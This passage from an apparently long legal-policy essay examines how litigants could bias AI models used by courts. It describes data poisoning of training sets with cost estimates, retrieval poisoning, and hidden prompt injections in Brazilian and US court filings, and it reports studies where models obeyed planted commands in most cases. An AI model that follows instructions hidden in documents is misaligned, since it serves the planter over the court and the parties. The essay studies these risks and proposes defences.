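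Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text favouring one company over a rival, at smaller shares of the training data. They used three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They then gave each model two answers that differed only in having the company names swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the one matching the planted preference.

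The table shows the change in that figure for their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), compared with a model trained on clean text.

| Planted share of training tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Post-training removed most of the effect, although the post-training data contained nothing about the companies. Planting a hundred times more text barely changed what remained. The test used 20 questions for each pair of companies, so a shift of 2.3 points is little more than one answer in 60 and could be chance.

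The planted text in these runs had labels marking a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tested the same content at the 0.1% share without labels, which is closer to how a litigant's articles would look. The unlabeled text produced a shift of 18.2 points before post-training, but no shift remained afterwards.

The evidence on model size is inconsistent. In the preference tests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift through post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15% at the highest share. Zhang and colleagues found lasting preferences in much larger models, perhaps because they used different post-training data. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained a backdoor better, and that the effects of plain statements outlasted those of simulated conversations.

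*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work that found a similar pattern at a larger scale, where a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But none of these experiments planted a lasting preference in a model close to commercial size, and none used a legal question.

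### How much planted text reaches a training set

Publishing a page online doesn't guarantee that it will be used to train a model. Newsom (2024) noted in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* that many companies start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and refine it. He saw little reason to worry that people would choose their words online to skew the data. That is reasonable for most writers, but a litigant with money at stake might do so.

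Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted as a web comment would end up in a training set. They divided the process into three stages:

- **A place to post.** They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive.
- **Text extraction.** When they put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
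- **Filtering.** Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. These were the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set.

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Someone would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. They would post only about 6,500 comments, because most of those pages have no comment section.

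Even 6,500 may be far too few. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 pages with one short comment each would plant a backdoor. Matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents would take 8,400 surviving comments, and an attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages to get that many.

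The 0.13% estimate is also uncertain. Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of web pages and posted nothing on real websites, so it doesn't account for moderators or some spam protections. Commercial laboratories may also collect and filter pages differently. The same method showed that online advertisements are a poor way to get text into training data, because their text doesn't appear in the saved pages.

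Someone could also tamper with training data through Wikipedia, since anyone can edit it and many companies train on it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of the English edition just before the site saves a downloadable copy. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training set they sampled from, so the altered text could have made up about 0.27% of the total. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia is only 0.067% of documents, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. People would almost certainly notice vandalism on that scale, and a litigant would care about only a few articles anyway.

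### Does the amount of planted text matter, or its share?

Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens. For that model, 0.001% of the training data is 520,000 tokens, not far from the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' largest model. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a commercial model, the same share is 150 million tokens. A litigant would need about four novels' worth of text for either model if the effect depends on the amount of text, but nearly 300 times as much for the commercial model if it depends on the share.

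For backdoors, the experiments favour the amount. For broader effects there is some support for the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>

Here ε is the corrupted share of the tokens and Δ is the relative increase in the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. C and a are fitted constants that varied with the model's size and the stage of training. Halder and colleagues also proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a small corrupted share moves the learned weights roughly in proportion to that share. This doesn't settle how much text it would take to shift a model's answers about a legal term, because general damage from random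 text is different from a change on one subject.

The amount of competing text on the same point may matter more than the size of the whole training set. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's answer reflects the balance of the passages that address a question. There are *n* honest passages, a fraction *p* of them favours the litigant, and the litigant plants *m* more that all do. The favourable fraction becomes:

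(m + pn) / (m + n)

Raising a model's chance of giving a particular answer from 40% to 50% takes one planted passage for every five honest ones. That is 200 passages if 1,000 honest ones address the point, and 200,000 if a million do. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real models also draw on related text.

On this reasoning, rare legal terms are the most exposed to tampering. Newsom expected models to understand "landscaping" because professional sites, news stories, advertisements and government records all use the word, but few of those pages are likely to discuss whether a trampoline counts as landscaping. An unusual exclusion in one industry's insurance policies might have only a few dozen pages about it, several of them by law firms that represent insurers.

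A judge may also be most tempted to ask a model about such a term, because dictionaries don't cover it. Related text about insurance and exclusions would still make the model favour a conventional reading, and post-training might remove the planted reading. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by planting readings of some clauses that have been written about a lot and others that have been written about less.

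Courts that work in smaller languages could face a similar problem. Graf and colleagues point out that planted text may more easily dominate a model's training data in a language with little text online.

The amount of text needed is also less of an obstacle for an organisation that publishes constantly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million articles by state-controlled or state-influenced media in FineWeb, a family of training sets drawn from the web. Even at 100 tokens each, they would total nearly 12 billion tokens, about 80 times the 150 million in the example above. The articles cover many subjects in 114 languages, so the amount of text on any one question is much smaller.

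State media usually publish openly, and a trade association could do the same, arguing year after year for its reading of a standard clause. If models learned that reading, this would not be tampering in the sense used here, because the association hid nothing. A judge who took a model's answer as evidence of ordinary usage would still be getting one side's argument.

### What would it cost?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest published price, which is for images. Many image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and put different pictures there. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections. In a simulated attack on one of them, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model misclassify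 a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The $60 figure doesn't apply directly to legal text. A company that crawls the web itself doesn't depend on a fixed public list of addresses, and labeling a picture is simpler than interpreting a contract. But Carlini and colleagues show that getting content into training data can be very cheap when the data is collected carelessly.

Writing the text is cheap too. At $12 per million tokens, the price used earlier for GPT-4.1 output, 520,000 tokens would cost about $6 and 150 million would cost $1,800. Even writing 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set, the share used in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, would cost $180,000.

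Getting the text into the training set costs more, and Graf and colleagues did not estimate how much. The table assumes 1 cent for a comment posted automatically, $1 for one posted by hand, and 50 tokens per comment. It also uses their finding that about 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering. The target is the 0.001% share that moved their largest model by 11 points before post-training.

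| What governs the effect | Tokens needed in the training set | Comments to post | Cost at 1 cent each | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of planted text | 520,000 | About 260,000 | $2,600 | $260,000 |
| Share of a 15-trillion-token set | 150 million | About 75 million | $750,000 | $75 million |

These 2026 estimates are rough. Posting prices could be well outside the assumed range, and 75 million comments would be hard to hide whatever they cost. A litigant could publish on its own websites for less, but these studies didn't measure how much of that text would survive filtering. More importantly, the estimates are for a shift that mostly disappeared in post-training, and no published experiment shows how much a lasting shift would cost.

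The amounts are still small compared with the money at stake in the largest disputes over the meaning of a word. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers disputed whether the destruction of the two towers was one "occurrence" or two, with roughly $3.5 billion depending on the answer.

To break even, a party must raise its chance of winning by the cost of the posting divided by the amount at stake. With $3.5 billion at stake, even spending $75 million requires an increase of only about 2 percentage points. In a $1 million dispute, spending $260,000 requires an increase of 26 points, which is implausible for a slight tilt in a tool the judge may not use. This calculation leaves out the penalties for getting caught, which could cost the party far more than the posting did.

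Large companies and governments could therefore afford to try, and their main obstacle is doubt about whether it would work. For an ordinary litigant, the price would be an obstacle only if the effect depends on the planted text's share of the training data. If it depends on the amount of planted text instead, the attempt would cost a few thousand dollars, which is less than many parties spend on an expert witness.

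### Timing and uncertainty about the result

Newsom's point about training cutoffs holds for a model that already exists, since nobody can add text to training that has finished. But companies keep releasing new models, and several may come out during a long case. The World Trade Center insurance litigation lasted more than five years. An insurer that uses the same clause in thousands of policies can also predict what it will argue about, and could start planting text before any particular dispute arises.

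The person planting the text would not control the schedule. A crawler has to visit the page while the text is there, and the company has to use that crawl, finish training and release the model before the judge asks. One of the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied took nearly a year to gather. Saved copies can help the planter, though, because a false edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot stays there even if an editor reverses it minutes later.

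An owner who fine-tunes its own model can test the result before release, but an outsider doesn't know which pages the company will keep, how it will post-train the model, or which product the judge will use. Experiments on small open models would help the outsider only a little, because the effects of model size and post-training are unclear.

Once a model is on sale, however, the outsider can ask it the question. A party that finds one favourable model among several could cite only that one in its brief. The court would then see an answer that the party had selected and perhaps influenced.

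Newsom's suggestion of asking several models protects less against planted text than against tampering by a single company's owner, because planted text can reach every model trained on the same public pages. Asking several is still worthwhile, since different filters and post-training might produce different answers.

### What companies and websites can do

Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that anyone who downloads it can tell whether the content has changed. Maintainers of six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined added such checks after the team warned them. For sites such as Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend saving pages in an unpredictable order or waiting long enough for editors to undo false changes.

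The researchers also searched two image collections for signs that someone had bought lapsed web addresses to plant pictures, and found no malicious case. This is mildly reassuring about images up to 2022, but it isn't evidence about legal text today.

Graf and colleagues suggest that companies remove comments from web pages before training or filter them separately. Companies could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare saved copies of a page to see what has been added. Websites can require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate what appears. WordPress, a common website system, runs 85% of the pages with comments in the study's sample, so improving its default settings could have a wide effect.

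Some developers filter training data by subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian-language material on topics where Russian law suppresses competing views. Its developers had a well-documented campaign to work from, including a network of more than 190 websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. This kind of filtering works only if someone knows which subject is under attack, and few developers will be checking for text that distorts the meaning of an insurance exclusion.

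Filters also seem to remove nonsense better than opinions. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies meaningfully intact. A slanted reading of a contract is an opinion an honest lawyer might hold, so a quality filter would probably not reject it.

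The best evidence would have to come from the companies that train the models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and measure what remains when training ends. A company could do the same by planting different amounts of text that give invented readings of an invented contract clause. That would show whether the effect at commercial scale depends on the amount of planted text or on its share of the training data, and whether ordinary post-training removes it.

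A court could look for planted text without waiting for that. Data poisoning, unlike a change to a system prompt, leaves its material on the public web, and Common Crawl keeps dated copies. If a party relies on a model's reading of an obscure clause, the other side's expert could search those archives for a sudden increase in pages that support that reading. Finding one would give the judge a reason to set the answer aside, though it wouldn't prove who wrote the text or that it had changed the model.

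## Could a litigant shift an answer through the documents a model reads when asked?

A litigant can put text in front of a model by publishing a web page or filing a brief, without touching the model's training. When a model retrieves documents to answer a question, the text only has to be available and easy to find at that time. Post-training removed most of the planted preferences in one set of experiments, but it can't help here because it happens before the model reads the text.

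Lawyers in Brazil and a plaintiff in Connecticut have hidden instructions for AI models in court filings, but nobody has shown that any of these attempts changed a ruling.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot with web search whether a policy that covers "landscaping" extends to an in-ground trampoline. The model turns the question into search queries, and a search service returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short summary called a snippet. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes how the model then reads these results, searches again if needed, and writes an answer from what it has collected. Many products also open some of the pages in full.

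An outsider can get pages into this process by writing them to match the model's searches. The same paper assumes an attacker who targets a group of related queries, because the model will probably run follow-up searches. Marketers already do this. A litigant might find it easier than most marketers do, since the briefs quote the disputed clause and a clerk is likely to type the same words. The litigant can also tell from the court's calendar roughly when someone will ask.

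Some search software uses a language model to judge which pages are relevant, and a page's text can influence that judgment. In a workshop exercise described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), the organisers added "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and snippet of a Wikipedia biography that normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol". The words exploited a known weakness in the ranking model's instructions, and the exercise tested whether participants would spot the manipulation in the top five results. Commercial search engines weigh many other signals, such as which sites link to a page, so adding three words would rarely be enough to raise a page's rank.

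### How much can a few pages change?

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added five texts per question to a database of millions, and the models then gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. They wrote each text for one question and put it straight into the database, so the 90% figure doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a page ranked in search results. Still, five texts is far fewer than the comments an attack through training data might need, which would number at least in the hundreds of thousands.

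Planted pages could mislead a model even if they are accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested search-based models with accurate pages about something similar to, but different from, what the question asked. The experimenters added these pages to real Google search results without publishing them, to avoid contaminating later tests. They warn that such pages may be harder to filter out than ordinary misinformation, because each is true by itself. The legal equivalent would be an accurate article about how another state's courts read the clause, or about an older version of the policy. A model that missed the difference could give the wrong answer while citing a genuine source.

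*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites press reports that companies use Reddit, a discussion site, to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search in order to sell products. A litigant could presumably hire the people who do this.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of publishing for chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to reach human readers. The paper also cites an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses.

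Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, doubt that the campaign explains such answers. In their own small audit of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They argue that chatbots refer to such sites mostly when credible outlets have published little on the question.

Much of the gap between the two results may come from the questions asked. Sadeghi and Blachez based theirs on false claims that the network had spread, and few reliable outlets write about events that never happened. Neither percentage shows whether the chatbots got the text through training or live search. The two explanations are compatible, because the network's owners may well have meant to influence chatbots and succeeded only on topics nobody else had written about.

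A gap in coverage is already a problem for a court. So little has been written about rare legal terms that a litigant wouldn't need millions of articles to fill one.

### Do models question what they are given?

A text that a model finds can change its answer only if the model relies on it. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. They asked the questions without documents, then with the correct documents, and then with altered versions. The altered versions changed details such as effective dates, exceptions and which act took precedence, but did not state the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to discount anything that seemed misleading.

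| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with true documents | Correct with altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three of these models scored lower than that when given altered documents, so the alterations steered them towards wrong answers rather than merely confusing them. With those documents, Gemini got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without any. Llama, which made the least use of the true documents, was least affected by the altered ones.

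The risk to courts is probably smaller than this suggests. A lawyer given only a doctored regulation would often get the answer wrong too, and in a real search the official text would compete with the planted one. The models are also about a year old or more. But while the other side would have every reason to point out that a brief misstated when a law took effect, nobody has the job of checking a web page that a clerk's chatbot happens to find.

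In a cruder test, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) added a false registry note to the facts of human-rights cases, with an outright command to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five models complied in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, with 30 cases per model. Rewording the question alone changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases. The compliance figures may overstate the note's effect, because the models might have found a violation in some of those cases anyway. The five models included Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

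### Instructions hidden in filings

Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model treats text in a document as an instruction instead of material to analyse. In a filing, such text can be invisible to a person and still reach the model. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that most AI systems extract all the text stored in a file, whatever its colour or size. Schlegel, a judge, had earlier raised the possibility as a thought exercise in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, asking whether court software might sometimes take in one document while the judge reads another.

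Brazil has most of the documented cases. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of the claim. Their petition contained hidden instructions for any AI model to contest it superficially and not challenge its documents. The wording suggests they were targeting the opposing lawyer's AI tool at least as much as the judge's. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the instructions had no effect. Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) reports that judges in São Paulo found hidden commands in one lawyer's standardised petitions while using AI tools under supervision. The commands told an AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief.

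The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, then looked for more hidden commands. Lawyers had told its judges about 11 decided cases that showed signs of them, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports that the court opened a police inquiry and said its own AI system had neutralised the attempts. By November the court had scanned almost six million filings. Software flagged 116, and people confirmed 40 of those, according to Bonin's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026).

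Forty filings in six million is one in 150,000, so the practice seems rare. But a scan finds only the kinds of concealment its designers thought of.

In September, Brazil's Supreme Court found its first case of hidden text meant to influence an AI model. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that a lawyer hid more than 400 words of argument, including the outcome he wanted, and admitted it. The justice handling the appeal said that he doesn't use AI to analyse cases. *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (Bernardes, 2026) describes a second case, in which the hidden text instructed the model to refuse all commands. If it had worked, it would have stopped the court from using the tool on that document, but it wouldn't have slanted the tool's answers.

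*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) describes an American case, *Elliot v. New York Bariatric Group*, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer hid text in his filing telling any AI model to agree with it. Someone at the Connecticut court noticed odd white space in the document. The judge barred the plaintiff from filing electronically, even though the court doesn't use AI to process filings. The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

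404 Media then gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This result is encouraging compared with the compliance rates above, but it comes from one test of one clumsy instruction, and a model's account of what influenced its answer is weak evidence.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts' administration, warns in *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) that a summary can look impartial even though a hidden instruction has contaminated it. A filter on the model's output can't easily detect a missing argument, although it can catch a leaked password. The council therefore tells courts to treat every filing as untrusted, separate the visible text from anything suspicious before a model receives it, and keep the suspicious text as evidence.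 Sagin reads the public documentation as showing that most Brazilian court systems had no such filter in May and depended on staff to review the output.

### Closed legal databases

A product that searches only a legal database such as Westlaw excludes most planted web pages, because the public cannot post material there. Getting a forged precedent into the database would be much harder than planting a misleading blog post online. Outsiders can still have some influence, because these databases also carry treatises, journal articles and practice notes, many written by practising lawyers who represent clients.

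TRF6, a Brazilian federal court, places a restriction of this kind on its research assistant. The instructions in *Assistente virtual para pesquisa jurisprudencial* (2025) forbid citing blogs, articles, books or social media, and treat any answer from the model's memory as void. They still let the model use commercial legal sites to find a law or put it in context, provided that the quoted text matches the official version. Commentary can therefore reach the model even though the model isn't allowed to cite it. The restriction is also only a prompt, which a model may not always follow.

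With a closed database, the owner rather than a litigant has the power to choose which documents the model reads. If a search finds 200 cases and the software gives the model the first 20, the owner could keep an unwelcome case out of the answer by moving it from 15th place to 40th. Every remaining citation would be real and accurate. Lawyers who search a database themselves have always depended on the publisher's ranking too, but they can read past the first 20 results.

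There is no evidence that Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis has done this for its own benefit, but both have interests of their own in the law. Thomson Reuters, for example, has sued a start-up for copying Westlaw's editorial summaries, so it has a stake in how courts read copyright law. The best protection is probably the opposing side's lawyers, who do their own research and will cite a helpful case that the judge's tool left out. That protection is weaker when one party has no lawyer or when both sides' lawyers use the same database.

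### Where does advocacy end?

Parties paid for favourable articles and research long before chatbots, and this is generally lawful. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on research about jury awards because Exxon had partly funded it. The justices could do that because they knew about the funding, which a model might leave out when summarising the same research.

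Ordinary advocacy can also sway a model strongly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which some models argued the two sides of real cases and others acted as judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged. Better advocates also win more often before human judges, so this isn't a sign of tampering. But a law firm can have a commercial model summarize its draft brief as often as it likes, revising the brief until the summary is favorable. If the court uses the same model, the firm will have tested its brief on a system much like the one assisting the judge.

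The Connecticut judge, Walter Spader Jr., wrote that the legal system expects parties to make their attempts to influence a decision openly and on the record, so that the other side can respond. That is a workable test for when this becomes improper, and it permits a persuasive brief but not hidden text. A signed article by an insurer's lawyer is ordinary advocacy, even if the lawyer hopes that chatbots will find it. If the insurer publishes the same article under an invented name to influence answers in a pending case, it is tampering in the sense used here, even if no law forbids it.

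### What traces does this route leave?

Anyone can read a web page, unlike a slant in a model's weights, which is invisible to a judge. If the chatbot lists its sources, a clerk can open them and check who wrote them and when they appeared. Hidden text in a filing leaves even better evidence, because the file stays in the court's records under the name of whoever submitted it. Sagin suggests copying the whole document into a plain text editor, where most hidden text becomes visible in seconds.

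These traces help only if someone looks. A clerk who gets a clear answer with eight links may open one or none, and the page that most shaped the answer may not be among them. Snippets from pages the model never opened can also influence the answer. The National Council of Justice warns that in courts with heavy caseloads, human review can become a formality unless the system shows where each statement came from. The lawyers who reported the 11 suspicious cases in Brazil did so after the court had decided them.

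Evidence from a web search also disappears faster than evidence in a case file. Site owners can edit or delete their pages, and the same search may return different results a week later. If the clerk saved only the answer, an investigator would have trouble finding out what the model had read.

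## Would a shifted answer change a court's decision?

Tampering affects a case only if it changes the model's answer, the new answer changes the judge's view, and that change alters the result. Researchers know much more about how models' answers vary than about how judges respond to them. Even without tampering, answers to close legal questions vary so much that a small deliberate bias would be hard to notice in any one case. Researchers mostly don't know whether a biased answer would persuade a judge, because none of the research discussed here gave judges a deliberately biased assistant.

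### How much do honest answers already vary?

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who oppose using chatbots as evidence of ordinary meaning, asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. It answered yes 68 times, no 18 times and "could be", if certain conditions were met, 14 times, according to their post *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Counting the 18 as no took some judgment, because the underlying article labelled them "could be, but not the traditional sense", as Waldon and colleagues point out. In a separate test, Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT that its yes was incorrect and asked again, and it switched to no.

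The choice of model can affect the answer more than random variation between runs does. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 the trampoline question ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes or leaned that way every time, while Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no every time. Judge Newsom had used Bard, which Google replaced with Gemini three months before his opinion came out.

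Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated several published experiments in legal interpretation and found that small changes could reverse the results:

- **Chance wording.** Newsom had first asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then about the trampoline. When Grimmelmann and his co-authors put both questions to GPT-3.5, they got a no. The second answer depended partly on how the model had happened to phrase the first. If the first answer repeated the words "ordinary meaning", for instance, the ratio of yes to no in the second fell by about 30%.
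- **Model version.** A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. One OpenAI model rated "second" over 100 times as probable as "first". A later version rated "first" more than twice as probable.
- **Order of options.** When the same question became multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and a Claude 3 model each picked option A with a probability above 90%, whichever date was option A.
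- **Technical settings.** Another experiment had measured how closely a model associates an insurance clause about floods with natural and man-made causes. Four reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave four different results. One supported the appeals court that had decided the real case and another contradicted it.

A judge's phrasing can have the same effect. In a red-teaming exercise, Waldon and colleagues tried to steer a model towards a chosen answer with questions that looked neutral. The model classified the job in Newsom's trampoline question as a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that the job was not typically landscaping. They used one small open model and a single output for each prompt, and present the result as a proof of concept.

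*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test that supports the same conclusion. It gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. The model gave the same judgment for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

That figure overstates the problem for courts, because some of the wordings were double negatives that would confuse people too, and many of the models were small or had no post-training. GPT-4, the only commercial model in the test, gave the same judgment for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

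Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with about 1,300 American English speakers who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time, using a cutoff chosen to fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub full of paint cracked and the paint leaked through the floor. Only 17% of people thought a policy for water escaping from an "internal source" covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

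Courts decide many questions that are harder than these. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They asked each model every question 20 times in identical words, with settings that should minimise chance variation. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%.

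These models are all at least a year old, and current ones may give more consistent answers. But a question that splits a panel of judges has good arguments on both sides, so models' answers may still vary however capable they become.

### How does this variation hide tampering?

Suppose tampering cut the share of yes answers to the trampoline question from 68% to 58%. A lawyer who thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has altered the model asks once and doesn't get a yes. The lawyer should raise that estimate only to about 1.3%, because the unaltered model also fails to give a yes 32% of the time. The lawyer would have to ask the question many times to tell this shift from chance variation.

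Reading an answer closely might not reveal that the model was tampered with. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the same model sometimes named opposite winners, and a legal expert who reviewed pairs of these answers found none of the analyses unsound. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments, and a model altered to favor one side could produce answers that differ in the same way.

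A party or company accused of tampering could also blame chance, a new version of the model or the wording of the judge's question, and it could rerun the question until the other answer appeared. One finding by Grimmelmann and colleagues would especially help a company suspected of training a model to favour it by name. When they swapped the spouses' first names in the prenuptial case, the chance that the model would immediately choose the second filing date rose from 18% to 49% in one version of GPT-4 and from 24% to 47% in another. Since swapping ordinary first names can shift a model's answers this much, a model whose reading of a contract changes when a particular company is a party hasn't necessarily been altered.

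Variation is also a problem for the tamperer, who can't be sure what answer a particular judge will get. A judge who asks twice and gets opposite answers has a good reason to ignore both. But someone who controls the model's training could try to make it give the same slanted answer every time. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. He suggested that answers with a common core were more likely to be correct. A model trained to give one slanted reading consistently would pass that test more easily than an untampered model whose answers varied.

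### Do judges follow what a model tells them?

The largest experiment with working judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a database of Pakistani law, along with training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant with a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the course.

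The judges used the tool mainly for legal research and help with writing. Those who received the specific training sent it about 212 prompts each. In a district where a typical share of judges had received the tool and the training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. This is good evidence that judges will use a model in their daily work, but it doesn't show how often an answer changed a judge's mind.

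The appeal rate wouldn't reveal a slant. If a model favoured landlords, more tenants and fewer landlords would lose, so the number of appeals might stay the same. The rate at which higher courts reverse the decisions would be a better measure, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those figures to take several years.

Older evidence concerns software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes the scores' effect on bail and sentencing decisions as modest or absent. In one experiment it covers, judges followed the software's recommendations 70% of the time. The software may have changed far fewer decisions than that, because judges could have reached many of the same ones without it. If they would have done so in 65% of cases, the software changed only 5% of decisions. In another experiment, participants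 changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the software's advice.

A chatbot may be more persuasive than a risk score because it gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. Unlike a bare number, it also gives the judge something to check.

Other experiments suggest that irrelevant information can sway judges. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Spamann and colleagues (2021) in which judges and students decided on sentences. An arbitrary number shown beforehand affected the sentences at least as much as precedent did. They also cite research by Swoopes and colleagues (2024) in which an AI model's consistent but wrong answers led users, who were not judges deciding real cases, to doubt their own correct beliefs.

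Two studies compare models with judges but don't test whether a model influences a judge, because neither gave its human participants a model's advice. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the judges responded more to how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A judge who cares most about the facts may not be moved much by a slanted account of the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions.

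None of these studies shows whether warnings would help judges resist a slanted model. In Pakistan, both groups with the assistant also had some teaching about AI's limits and biases, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving judges a case and an assistant, secretly varying which side the assistant favoured, and warning half of the judges. They would need to use invented cases, so that no real party could be harmed, and tell the judges about the manipulation afterwards.

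### When would a judge's new view change the result?

Many cases are decided on grounds other than the question put to the model. Newsom's chatbot answers did not decide *Snell*, and in *Deleon* an earlier decision bound the court. A slanted answer matters most when the meaning of the disputed word is the only issue left to decide.

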